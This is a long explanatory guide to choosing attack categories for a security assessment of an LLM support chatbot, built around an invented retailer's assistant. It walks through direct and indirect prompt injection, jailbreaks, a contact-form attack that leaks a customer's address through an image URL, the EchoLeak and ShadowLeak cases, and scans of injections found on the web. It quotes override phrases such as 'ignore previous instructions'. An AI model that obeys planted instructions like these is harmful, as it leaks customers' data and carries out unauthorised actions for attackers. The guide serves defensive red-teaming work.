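# Choosing attack categories for a security assessment of an LLM chatbot

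## What a chatbot security assessment tests

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict what text comes next. In a chatbot, the user types a message and the model continues the text with a reply. Many businesses also let their chatbots read customer records or take actions such as cancelling an order. Anyone who can steer the model's output can then sometimes access those records or trigger those actions.

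A security assessment looks for ways to attack a chatbot before a real attacker finds them. Testers attack the product with its owner's permission and report what worked. Practitioners usually call this red teaming. A campaign is one assessment of one product, with a fixed time limit, budget and scope. Its planners cannot try every kind of attack, so they have to decide early which ones to include.

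### The parts of a chatbot product

The running example is an invented online retailer with a support assistant on its website. Customers ask the assistant about deliveries, returns and faulty goods. To answer, it reads the retailer's help articles and messages that customers have submitted through a contact form, so when one customer asks about a kettle, it may read what another customer wrote about the same kettle. It can also look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 without staff approval.

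The retailer rents its model from an AI developer. The retailer's software sends the model text and gets text back. The model's only information about the shop is what the software puts in that text. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is not normally visible to customers. The instructions here are to be polite, stick to orders and products, and offer a refund only when goods arrive damaged. The software then adds the conversation so far, which it resends with every new message because the model keeps no record between replies. Finally, it searches the help articles and customer messages for passages relevant to the question and pastes in the best matches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

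Tools are functions the model can call to read data or to act. Because the model cannot open a database by itself, it writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary code carries the request out. The result is added to the text the model uses for its next step. The retail assistant has an order lookup tool and a refund tool. Around them is conventional software, including a login page, an order database, and a search index.

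*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats all of this as the system to secure, including the monitoring and the human operators, because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in one that can write to a database. Security also depends on which part enforces a rule. If the $50 limit were only a sentence in the system prompt, a customer could remove it by getting the model to disregard that sentence. In the example, the code behind the refund tool rejects any larger sum, so no wording can raise the limit. The point where the model's request reaches that code is a trust boundary, a place where data pass between parties or components trusted to different degrees. The contact form is another, because anyone can write in it and the model reads the result.

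### One stream of text

The model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the old message about the kettle as one continuous sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security flaws in LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

Developers put special tags around each passage to label it as the operator's, the user's, the model's own or a tool's. The labels are ranked, so the model should use a tool's output as information without treating it as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models follow the labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only from the tags.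 Then they ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probes gave the passages of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words.

That trial used one small open model, though the researchers found a similar pattern in others. They also tried 1,000 times to make an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task) leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about roles, and 70% of the time where they measured the most. Writing style seems to affect the model more than the tags do, and an attacker can choose the style even though he cannot change the tags.

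Security engineers have seen data mixed with commands before, most famously in SQL injection, where someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's input, so the input can never become part of the command. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the same solution does not work for prompt injection because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, and natural language has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. The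 model only predicts the next token, and nothing inside it marks that line as data.

It is less clear how far prompt injection can be fixed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data in one shared representation without enforced separation. The proof does not rule out perfect prevention in designs that enforce separation, and it does not show how often attacks will succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be mitigated as effectively as SQL injection. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft are more hopeful in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), where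 they expect layered defences to bring prompt injection largely under control, though not to eliminate it.

This disagreement matters less to a tester than it might seem, because on either view some attack of this kind will probably work against today's products. The useful things to find out are how hard the attack is and what the attacker gets. According to David C, the attack can do no more harm than an attacker with direct access to the tools could. For the retail assistant, that means access to other people's orders and repeated $50 refunds.

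### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it, or its operator instructed it, to refuse. For example, a customer asks the retail assistant for a rude limerick about a delivery driver, and it refuses. The customer then asks for a play in which a character recites the limerick, and the assistant writes it.

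Direct prompt injection is user input that overrides the operator's instructions to the model. For example, a retailer tells its assistant to discuss only orders and products. A customer types that this rule is suspended for the day, asks for a pasta recipe, and gets one. This breaks only the retailer's rule, because developers don't train models to refuse pasta recipes.

In indirect prompt injection, somebody other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, a man fills in a contact form with a complaint about his kettle and adds that any assistant reading the message should end its reply with the word "marmalade". Weeks later, a woman asks the assistant about the same kettle, the software retrieves his message, and the answer she gets ends in "marmalade". The man only needed access to something the assistant would later read. According to OWASP's *AI security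 testing*, guidance from a non-profit software-security project, the attacker is usually outside the conversation in this way.

Writers disagree about what "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" cover. Willison (2024), who named prompt injection in 2022, complains that people keep using the term to mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injections under "direct prompting attacks". Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection, or its goal.

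Willison's distinction is more useful for planning because it shows who can fix each problem. The limerick example mostly tests the training of a model that the retailer rents and cannot retrain. The marmalade example tests how the retailer built its own product, and the retailer could stop passing one customer's messages into another customer's chat right away.

### Goals, categories and methods

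Lists of "attacks" often mix adversary goals, attack categories and attack methods. An adversary goal is the outcome an attacker wants, such as an unauthorised refund or another customer's address. An attack category is a class of attacks that a team tests and reports together, such as indirect prompt injection. An attack method is a distinct way of making an attack within a category work. For example, an attacker who wants a refund he is not owed might plant instructions in a retailer's contact form. Making the message look like a note from the retailer's staff is one method, and spreading the instructions over several messages that each look innocent is another. Changing "refund" to "reimbursement" is not a separate method, because it changes only the wording.

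Testers can't always tell beforehand whether attacks use different methods or are variants of one. Ye and colleagues attacked models with text that imitated the models' own reasoning, then had another model rewrite the text to keep the argument but remove the imitation. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 61% to 10%. Swapping a plausible argument for an absurd one barely changed the success rate (63% against 60%). A tester who sorted these attacks by argument would have counted many methods, when the only one was imitating the model's reasoning.

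An attacker can use the same direct prompting techniques to get forbidden content, private data or control of a tool, so NIST's taxonomy lists some attack classes several times, once under each goal. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a single attack that would fit under four headings: it arrives in a poisoned document, hides behind odd Unicode characters, leaks the system prompt and triggers a tool that has too many privileges. Categories overlap even in the best-known list, OWASP's top ten. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, though an attacker may well use prompt injection to get sensitive information.

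Microsoft's testers record the actor, technique, weakness and impact of an attack separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their mail. Hidden text in the email gets the assistant to output a malicious link. The weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, and the impact depends on what happens to the person who clicks the link.

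### Benchmarks, penetration tests and campaigns

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs that produces a score. Anyone can repeat it, and buyers can use it to compare models. Because developers can patch a model against public test prompts or train on them, a high score does not show that the model is secure, though a low score does show weakness, as NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out. For example, six OpenAI models from 2025 had complied with no more than 4% of harmful requests, whether users asked plainly or used standard jailbreaks. When Ye and colleagues used imitated reasoning on the 313 requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark, the three GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. A campaign looks for failures like this that nobody has yet written a test for. It also tests a particular product, including parts that no public benchmark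 contains, such as the retailer's refund tool.

A conventional penetration test also attacks a particular product, but it targets the ordinary software. The two kinds of work overlap. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an AI video-processing service whose serious flaw was in an outdated component, not the model. The component let a crafted video file reach the company's internal network. OWASP recommends combining the two kinds of testing and testing the checks on tool calls directly, without going through the model. For the retail assistant, a tester would send the order lookup a request for a stranger's order and see whether the code refuses it. The campaign tests whether a customer can get the model to send such a request.

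Ordinary software flaws are usually reproducible, but a model can give different replies to the same input, so OWASP asks for repeated runs and a rate instead of a single pass or fail. If an attack works on 2% of independent attempts, ten test runs would miss it about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power is 0.82), yet an attacker who tried it a hundred times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. NVIDIA puts less emphasis on rates and holds that a failure seen once is enough to show that it can happen. However, a single failure doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need to steal $50 from the retailer.

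Repeating each attack quickly increases the number of test runs. The retail assistant takes in text through the chat box, the help articles and the contact form. Testing ten categories with five methods each through all three, ten times over, takes 1,500 runs, before anyone varies the wording or extends an attack over a long conversation. Software can run the attacks overnight, but people still have to adapt them to this shop's refund rules and decide which of the odd replies did any harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built a tool to automate much of their own testing, advise keeping people involved. The same few weeks also have to cover work other than running attacks. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an assessment into eight phases, including planning, mapping the attack surface, reporting and remediation.

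Some attack categories will go untested. OWASP wants the team to decide its minimum coverage before testing starts and to list the untested categories as findings in its report.

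## Who attacks chatbots and what they want

A team needs to know who might attack the product and what they would gain before it can decide which attack categories to leave out. Eight attacker goals are plausible for the retail assistant, though some matter more to the retailer than others.

| Adversary goal | Likely attacker | Access and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Steal other people's data | A dishonest customer, or an outsider who plants instructions | An account and a few minutes of chat, or a contact-form message and a way to get the data out |
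| Trigger unauthorised actions | A customer who wants a refund he isn't owed | An account, an order and repeated attempts |
| Obtain forbidden content | Any user | The chat box and a few minutes |
| Extract a binding promise or embarrass the retailer | A customer or a prankster | The chat box and a screenshot |
| Use the retailer's computing budget | Someone who wants free access to a model, or a thief who sells access | The chat box for small amounts, a stolen access key for large ones |
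| Stop the service | A prankster or a competitor | One contact-form message, or a script that sends many requests |
| Copy the model | A rival AI developer | A very large number of prompts |
| Reach other users | A scammer | One contact-form message |

The evidence for these goals is uneven. Researchers demonstrated some of the most serious attacks, which have no known victims. The clearest financial loss on record came from an honest customer's question.

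### Stealing data and triggering actions

Attackers can sometimes steal data through a chatbot without having an account on it. In 2025 Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and gathered other company data. It then put the data into a web request that the attacker could see.

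*EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of what its title calls the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection against a product in use, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack used invisible text in an email to make the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained data from them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims either.

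At the retailer, an outsider could plant similar instructions through the contact form, but the stolen data would appear in another customer's chat, where he couldn't read it. He would need a way to get it out, such as a chat window that automatically loads images from any address the model writes. Testers should check for this early, because the attack is much less useful to him without it.

Refund fraud is easier because the customer sees every reply and can adjust his next message. A hundred successful refunds would be worth up to $5,000 to him.

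Outsiders have also started trying to make AI systems spend money or destroy data. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes instructions found on live websites. One site contained code instructing visiting AI agents to sign their users up for a paid "pro plan", another had instructions for agents to delete their database, and a third had commands to wipe a Linux computer and crash it. The company sells protection against such attacks, and its researchers found attempts but no agents that had obeyed. The retail assistant doesn't browse the web, so these pages can't reach it, but someone could type the same kind of instruction into the contact form.

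### Forbidden content

Hackers who want forbidden content often give the model a fictional scenario. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group, tracked as UNC2814, that told Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor. The group wanted help finding flaws in routers and other devices. An Android malware program called PROMPTSPY automatically sent Gemini a built-in prompt that gave the model a harmless role, then used the answers to operate the victim's phone.

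Both used the developer's model directly. A shop's chatbot would offer them little extra, except that the requests would come from the shop's account and the shop would pay for them. For the retailer, the main risk from forbidden content is embarrassment, as when someone asks for a rude limerick in order to post the answer online.

### Promises and honest mistakes

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-documented case of a chatbot's promise costing its operator money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund.

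Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used an LLM, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply to one anyway.

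The ruling would probably not help an attacker much, because Moffatt's claim succeeded on the grounds that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. A customer who spends an hour manipulating the retail assistant into promising him free kettles would struggle to show reasonable reliance, though he could still publish the conversation.

Moffatt wasn't attacking anything, but there is good reason for a security campaign to include accidental failures. The "actor" in Bullwinkel and colleagues' threat model can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by chance. The operator is harmed either way, and an attacker who hears about an accidental failure can repeat it.

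Checking whether the assistant states the returns policy correctly means comparing its answers to many ordinary questions with the policy. This takes no skill in attacking systems and could use up the time available in a short campaign. A security assessment can sensibly include accidents that cross a trust boundary, such as showing an honest customer somebody else's address. The people who maintain the help articles can test for wrong answers about return dates, and the security team can pass on any it finds.

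### The computing budget, outages and copied models

Every reply costs the retailer money, so anyone who gets the assistant to do their homework is spending the retailer's budget. Someone who steals the access key that the retailer's software uses to call the model can spend far more.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers trying to avoid paying for models. One group tried a script that gets past identity checks to open premium accounts, then cancels them immediately. Another used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one address. Google warns that such tools could also support the resale of unauthorised access.

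Attackers may steal keys without using prompts. In late March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from different developers. The group got in through compromised packages in PyPI, the public library of Python code, and through malicious changes proposed to the projects on GitHub. It added a program that stole cloud keys and other credentials, then worked with ransomware and extortion groups to make money from the stolen credentials.

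According to Google, the compromise could also have exposed many victims' keys to AI services. If the retailer's assistant used LiteLLM, an attacker could have obtained the assistant's key without opening the chat, and testing the chatbot's replies would not have revealed the problem. Google saw this pattern more widely in early 2026, when attackers had not found new ways past the core security of leading models and so targeted the software around them.

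An attacker who wants to stop the service can make the model waste time or produce rubbish. In a scan of public websites, Google found a page that lured AI systems to a second page, which sent an endless stream of text. At the retailer, a contact-form message telling the assistant to answer in gibberish could spoil every conversation about one kettle until someone deleted it.

Attackers usually copy a model by distillation, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them. TechInformed reports that attackers used one set of more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning for this purpose. Google (2026) attributed the frequent copying attempts it saw to private companies around the world. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling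 American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026).

Model copying is mainly a problem for AI developers. The retailer rents its model, and a rival developer could query the same model more easily directly than through the shop's support chat. The retailer can reasonably leave this attack out of its campaign.

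### Reaching other users

Scammers can use a chatbot to reach people who trust it. Unit 42 found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Another site impersonated a betting company, and text in its footer told AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got an advertisement past a deployed AI reviewer.

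The retail assistant gives scammers a more direct route to customers. The man who made it say "marmalade" could have planted a link to a fake returns page instead. A customer who had asked about a faulty kettle would see the link on the retailer's own website and have little reason to suspect it.

### Prompt injections on the open web

Researchers can count the instructions that people plant on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search also covered pages from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. About half of the 31,206 matches were real instructions to AI systems. The rest included tutorials and articles about prompt injection. In Common Crawl, the injections came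 from 285 of 24.8 million sites, or about one in 87,000.

| What the instructions were for | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

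Some of the 15,387 injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than that.

Few of these injections sought data or tried to run commands. The most common wording told the AI system reading it to output random numbers. In Common Crawl, 81% of the injections came from site operators, many of whom wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. Comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.8%. The injections that did seek data or try to run commands were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which often have access to user records and internal systems.

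The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models and found that smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Contact-form messages are plain text, so the higher rate is more relevant to the retailer.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found very different results in *BrowseSafe++*. Most of them work at Perplexity, an AI company, and they studied pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They built 32,187 test cases from injections on those pages and kept another 6,488 from an older benchmark. In the combined set, 43% of the injections were meant to cause an unauthorised action, 34% to disrupt the agent's task, and 18% to obtain data.

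Fewer than 0.1% of the attacks in the web archive sought data. The older benchmark cases can't explain the gap, because even if all 6,488 of them had been about data theft, 399 of the newer cases would have been too. That is 1.2% of the newer cases, still about fifteen times the share in the archive.

The difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. The browser agent read emails, shared documents and forums, many of which a public archive doesn't contain. A classifier also picked out many of the suspicious pages, so the researchers could find injections that didn't use a known phrase. But some of the injections resemble those in a published research benchmark, so part of this traffic may have come from people testing the agent. The retailer should give these figures more weight than the archive's, because a contact form is more like an inbox or a forum than like a company's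 home page.

Both kinds of count go out of date. Chen and colleagues labelled each injection by attack type, position on the page and goal, and found 133 new combinations of these labels in the first nine months of 2026. Google scanned Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to deter AI visitors, with a small number of crude attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the growth may have started from very few cases.

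### What these reports cannot see

Google points out that Common Crawl leaves out sites behind logins and most social media. It also leaves out what people type into a private chat or contact form, so the scans cannot show how often customers try to trick a shop's assistant into giving refunds. That evidence is in the shop's own chat logs and refund records, if it keeps them.

Threat-intelligence teams tend to miss different attacks. Google's analysts can study accounts that misuse Gemini and break-ins that Google's responders investigate, but they are less likely to notice an attack on a small retailer that uses another company's model. Google (2026) reported no direct attacks on AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced and often work for governments, but that report covers only what Google observed. An attack like ShadowLeak could easily go unobserved because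 it might leave no record on the victim's side.

The reports also say more about attempts than about harm. A hidden instruction on a website proves only that somebody wrote it.

### Do real attackers use simple methods?

Some researchers hold that real attackers don't compute gradients. Computing gradients means using a model's internal values to work out which changes to an input will bring the output closer to what the attacker wants. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which the retailer's customers don't have.

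Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that attackers often use simple techniques. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the 2022 study examined 100 webpages that appeared to have been designed to fool a machine-learning phishing detector and had got past it. The scammers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. This is thin evidence about chatbots because it covers only 100 pages and one type of detector, but Microsoft's testers reached the same view in January 2025 after testing more than 100 AI products. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They also noted that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than computed ones.

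An attack can be complex even if each prompt is simple. In one operation, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They wrote every prompt by hand, but they needed a good understanding of the whole system to plan the sequence.

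Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the claim. Google found few signs of the advanced methods that researchers had published, and Unit 42 mainly saw instructions disguised as security updates or compliance tests. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections simply tried to replace the model's task. However, they had searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed subtler injections.

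Attackers may use simple methods because they lack the skill for anything else, or because simple methods take little effort and work well enough. AI is making lack of skill less of a barrier. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using AI to speed up research, deception and malware development. By May, it had found a criminal group with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that let attackers bypass two-factor login, and had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to find the flaw. In November, Google described attackers moving from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate their attacks.

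The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models broke into a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which is less than the retailer pays out in four refunds.

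The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An ordinary criminal would have to get past the safeguards or find a capable model without them. The target also wasn't a chatbot. Even so, the retailer's order database is on a network too, and expert work on a hard target no longer has to cost much.

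Chen and colleagues ran a test that more closely resembles an attack on the retail assistant. They started with injections found on real pages, which worked on only a few percent of tasks when used unchanged. After each failure, one model analyzed what the target agent had done and another rewrote the injection. On average across the target agents, at least one attempt worked in 79% of cases.

An attacker could do much the same to the retailer. He could submit a complaint about a kettle, open a chat to see how the assistant used it, and have a model write a better complaint. He would see less than the researchers' software did and probably succeed less often. The attack would still begin with an ordinary message, so simple methods remain the right place to start testing. But a method that would take a person days of rewriting is still worth considering, since an attacker can now have a model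 do the rewriting.

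## The published lists of attack categories

People planning a campaign can draw on lists published by OWASP, NIST and MITRE instead of thinking up every possible attack themselves. OWASP lists risks to an application. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the steps an attacker takes. NIST sorts attacks partly by what the attacker is trying to do to the AI system.

A single attack on the retail assistant shows the difference. Suppose the man who planted the word "marmalade" now wants another customer's home address. In a new message about the kettle, he instructs the assistant to look up the order of whoever is asking and write the web address of an image, with that person's home address included in it. When a woman asks about the kettle, the assistant follows the instructions. Her chat window loads the image automatically, which sends her home address to the man's server.

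### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications

OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its Top 10 in August, with an order that reflects both a vote among practitioners and a record of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describe the entries, which would look like this at the retailer:

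| Entry | What can go wrong | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. It can arrive as text, images, audio or video. | A contact-form message changes the answer that another customer gets. |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data through a channel that should not carry it. | The assistant gives a customer somebody else's address. |
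| 3. Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, so a bad output can do damage. | The order lookup can read every customer's orders, although each chat concerns only one customer. |
| 4. Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or software component turns out to be unsafe. | Criminals tamper with the software that connects the shop to its model. |
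| 5. Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the data used for training, fine-tuning or search to plant a weakness or a bias. | False complaints fill the search index, and the assistant warns customers off a good kettle. |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Requests use so much computing that the service slows down or the bill soars, or someone copies the model from its answers. | A prankster sends puzzles that cost far more to answer than ordinary questions. |
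| 7. Misinformation | The model gives a wrong but believable answer, and a person or another program acts on it. | The assistant gives the wrong deadline for returns. |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | A user gets hold of text that the software gives the model out of the user's sight. | A customer gets the assistant to print its refund rules. |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index behind a RAG system lets bad text in or private text out. | A search brings up a private message from another customer. |
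| 10. Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it. | The chat window loads an image from any address the model writes. |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and RAG systems often compare embeddings to find text relevant to a question.

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition has the same ten categories as the 2025 edition, but eight have moved and one has a new name. The code LLM06, for example, meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption, so anyone who cites an OWASP code should also give the edition. However, a table in Cyber Security News puts unbounded consumption tenth in the 2026 list, its place in 2025.

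The renamed entry is hidden context exposure. In 2025 it covered only leaked system prompts, but it now covers everything the software adds out of the user's sight, including tool descriptions. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a support chatbot whose system prompt contains the code for premium customers. An attacker gets the chatbot to reveal the prompt and uses the code to pose as a premium customer. In another example, the attacker learns only the tools' names and the inputs each one needs, which helps him target his next injection.

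OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover the entire system prompt. A leak would be a minor finding at the retailer, because its prompt contains only rules of conduct and the $50 refund limit is in code. It would be a serious finding at a company that had put a password in the prompt.

The list includes misinformation, which needs no attacker, and it mixes attacks and their results with design weaknesses such as excessive agency and improper output handling. The kettle attack therefore belongs under at least four entries. The man used prompt injection, the search index let his message into another customer's chat, the chat window loaded an address without checking it, and the woman's home address leaked.

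OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives an example that fits several entries in the list. An assistant summarises a person's email, but the software it uses can also send messages. A malicious email gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. This is an indirect prompt injection that ends in data theft, but OWASP uses it to illustrate excessive agency because that category leads to the most useful fixes. The developer could install a tool that only reads mail, give the assistant read-only permission, or have the user press "send" on every message.

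This overlap helps developers see the same attack from several sides and may lead them to an easier fix, but it causes trouble for testers who treat the ten entries as a checklist of separate attacks.

### The OWASP list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries include memory poisoning and rogue agents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Invicti explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor that has tools, remembers things between sessions and triggers events elsewhere. OWASP considers neither list complete on its own.

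The retail assistant falls between the two because it has no memory of earlier chats but can pay out money. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, describes several that apply to the assistant.

A "confused deputy" is a program that has more privileges than the person giving it instructions. A chatbot's order lookup tool, for example, may have permission to read every order because any customer might ask about theirs. If the tool runs every request the model sends without checking the customer's permissions, a customer can get the chatbot to fetch a stranger's order, even though the customer has no direct access to the database.

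Agents can also combine tools in ways that nobody planned. Even if each tool follows its own rules, an agent can fetch private data with one and put it in a reply that the wrong person sees. A team that tested the retailer's tools only one at a time could miss this.

Memory poisoning means planting text in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. Text planted in the retailer's store of customer messages can have a similar effect, although the store isn't a memory in the usual sense. Invicti notes that an injection in a RAG system's documents affects every later conversation that reads it, so an injection in one message about a kettle can affect many customers. A team that skipped memory poisoning because its chatbot "has no memory" would miss this risk.

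### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacker behaviour modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional computer attacks. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain that conventional security models remain essential but do not fully cover the routes that AI opens to attackers.

MITRE ATLAS is organized into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as probing the model's interface. In February 2026 the catalogue had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies, according to insidejob's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). A few months earlier, version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). An assessment plan based on version 5.0.0 could therefore miss more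 than a dozen techniques.

Tactics, such as reconnaissance, are steps toward an adversary's goal, though the two are easy to confuse. The man with the kettle wants an address. He might first ask the assistant about the kettle himself, to find out whether it repeats anything from his message. Then he has to plant instructions that the assistant will follow, get it to fetch the order, and get the data out.

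Testers can use this sequence to learn more from a failed attack. Suppose the assistant reads the message, looks up the order and writes the image address, but the chat window refuses to load it. The team might record under OWASP's heading of sensitive information disclosure that nothing leaked. A record of the steps would show that only the chat window prevented the theft, and that redesigning the window could let the next attempt through.

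Version 5.0.0 also added a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The labels can help a team start with methods that have worked outside a laboratory, though a technique can move to a stronger label at any time.

### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 (latest edition March 2025), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It defines three objectives: disrupting reliable access to the model (availability breakdown), making it produce incorrect output (integrity violation), and learning about its training data (privacy compromise). For generative AI, it adds misuse, which means getting around restrictions on what the model may be used for.

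The three older objectives come from work on predictive AI, systems that classify or forecast. Cisco, which co-wrote the 2025 update, says the previous edition focused on those systems and covered generative AI only in a preliminary way. As a result, the objectives fit a shop's chatbot a little awkwardly. The kettle attack is an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy, but the stolen address comes from an order database, not from training data. No objective specifically covers a refund that a customer isn't owed. It would probably count as an integrity violation or as misuse, but a planner reading either name wouldn't think of the $50 the shop lost.

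The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge, which is more helpful because a team can rule out attacks that nobody in its threat model could carry out. For example, some attacks require control of the training data or a copy of the model, and the retailer's customers have neither.

### A map of 507 attack types

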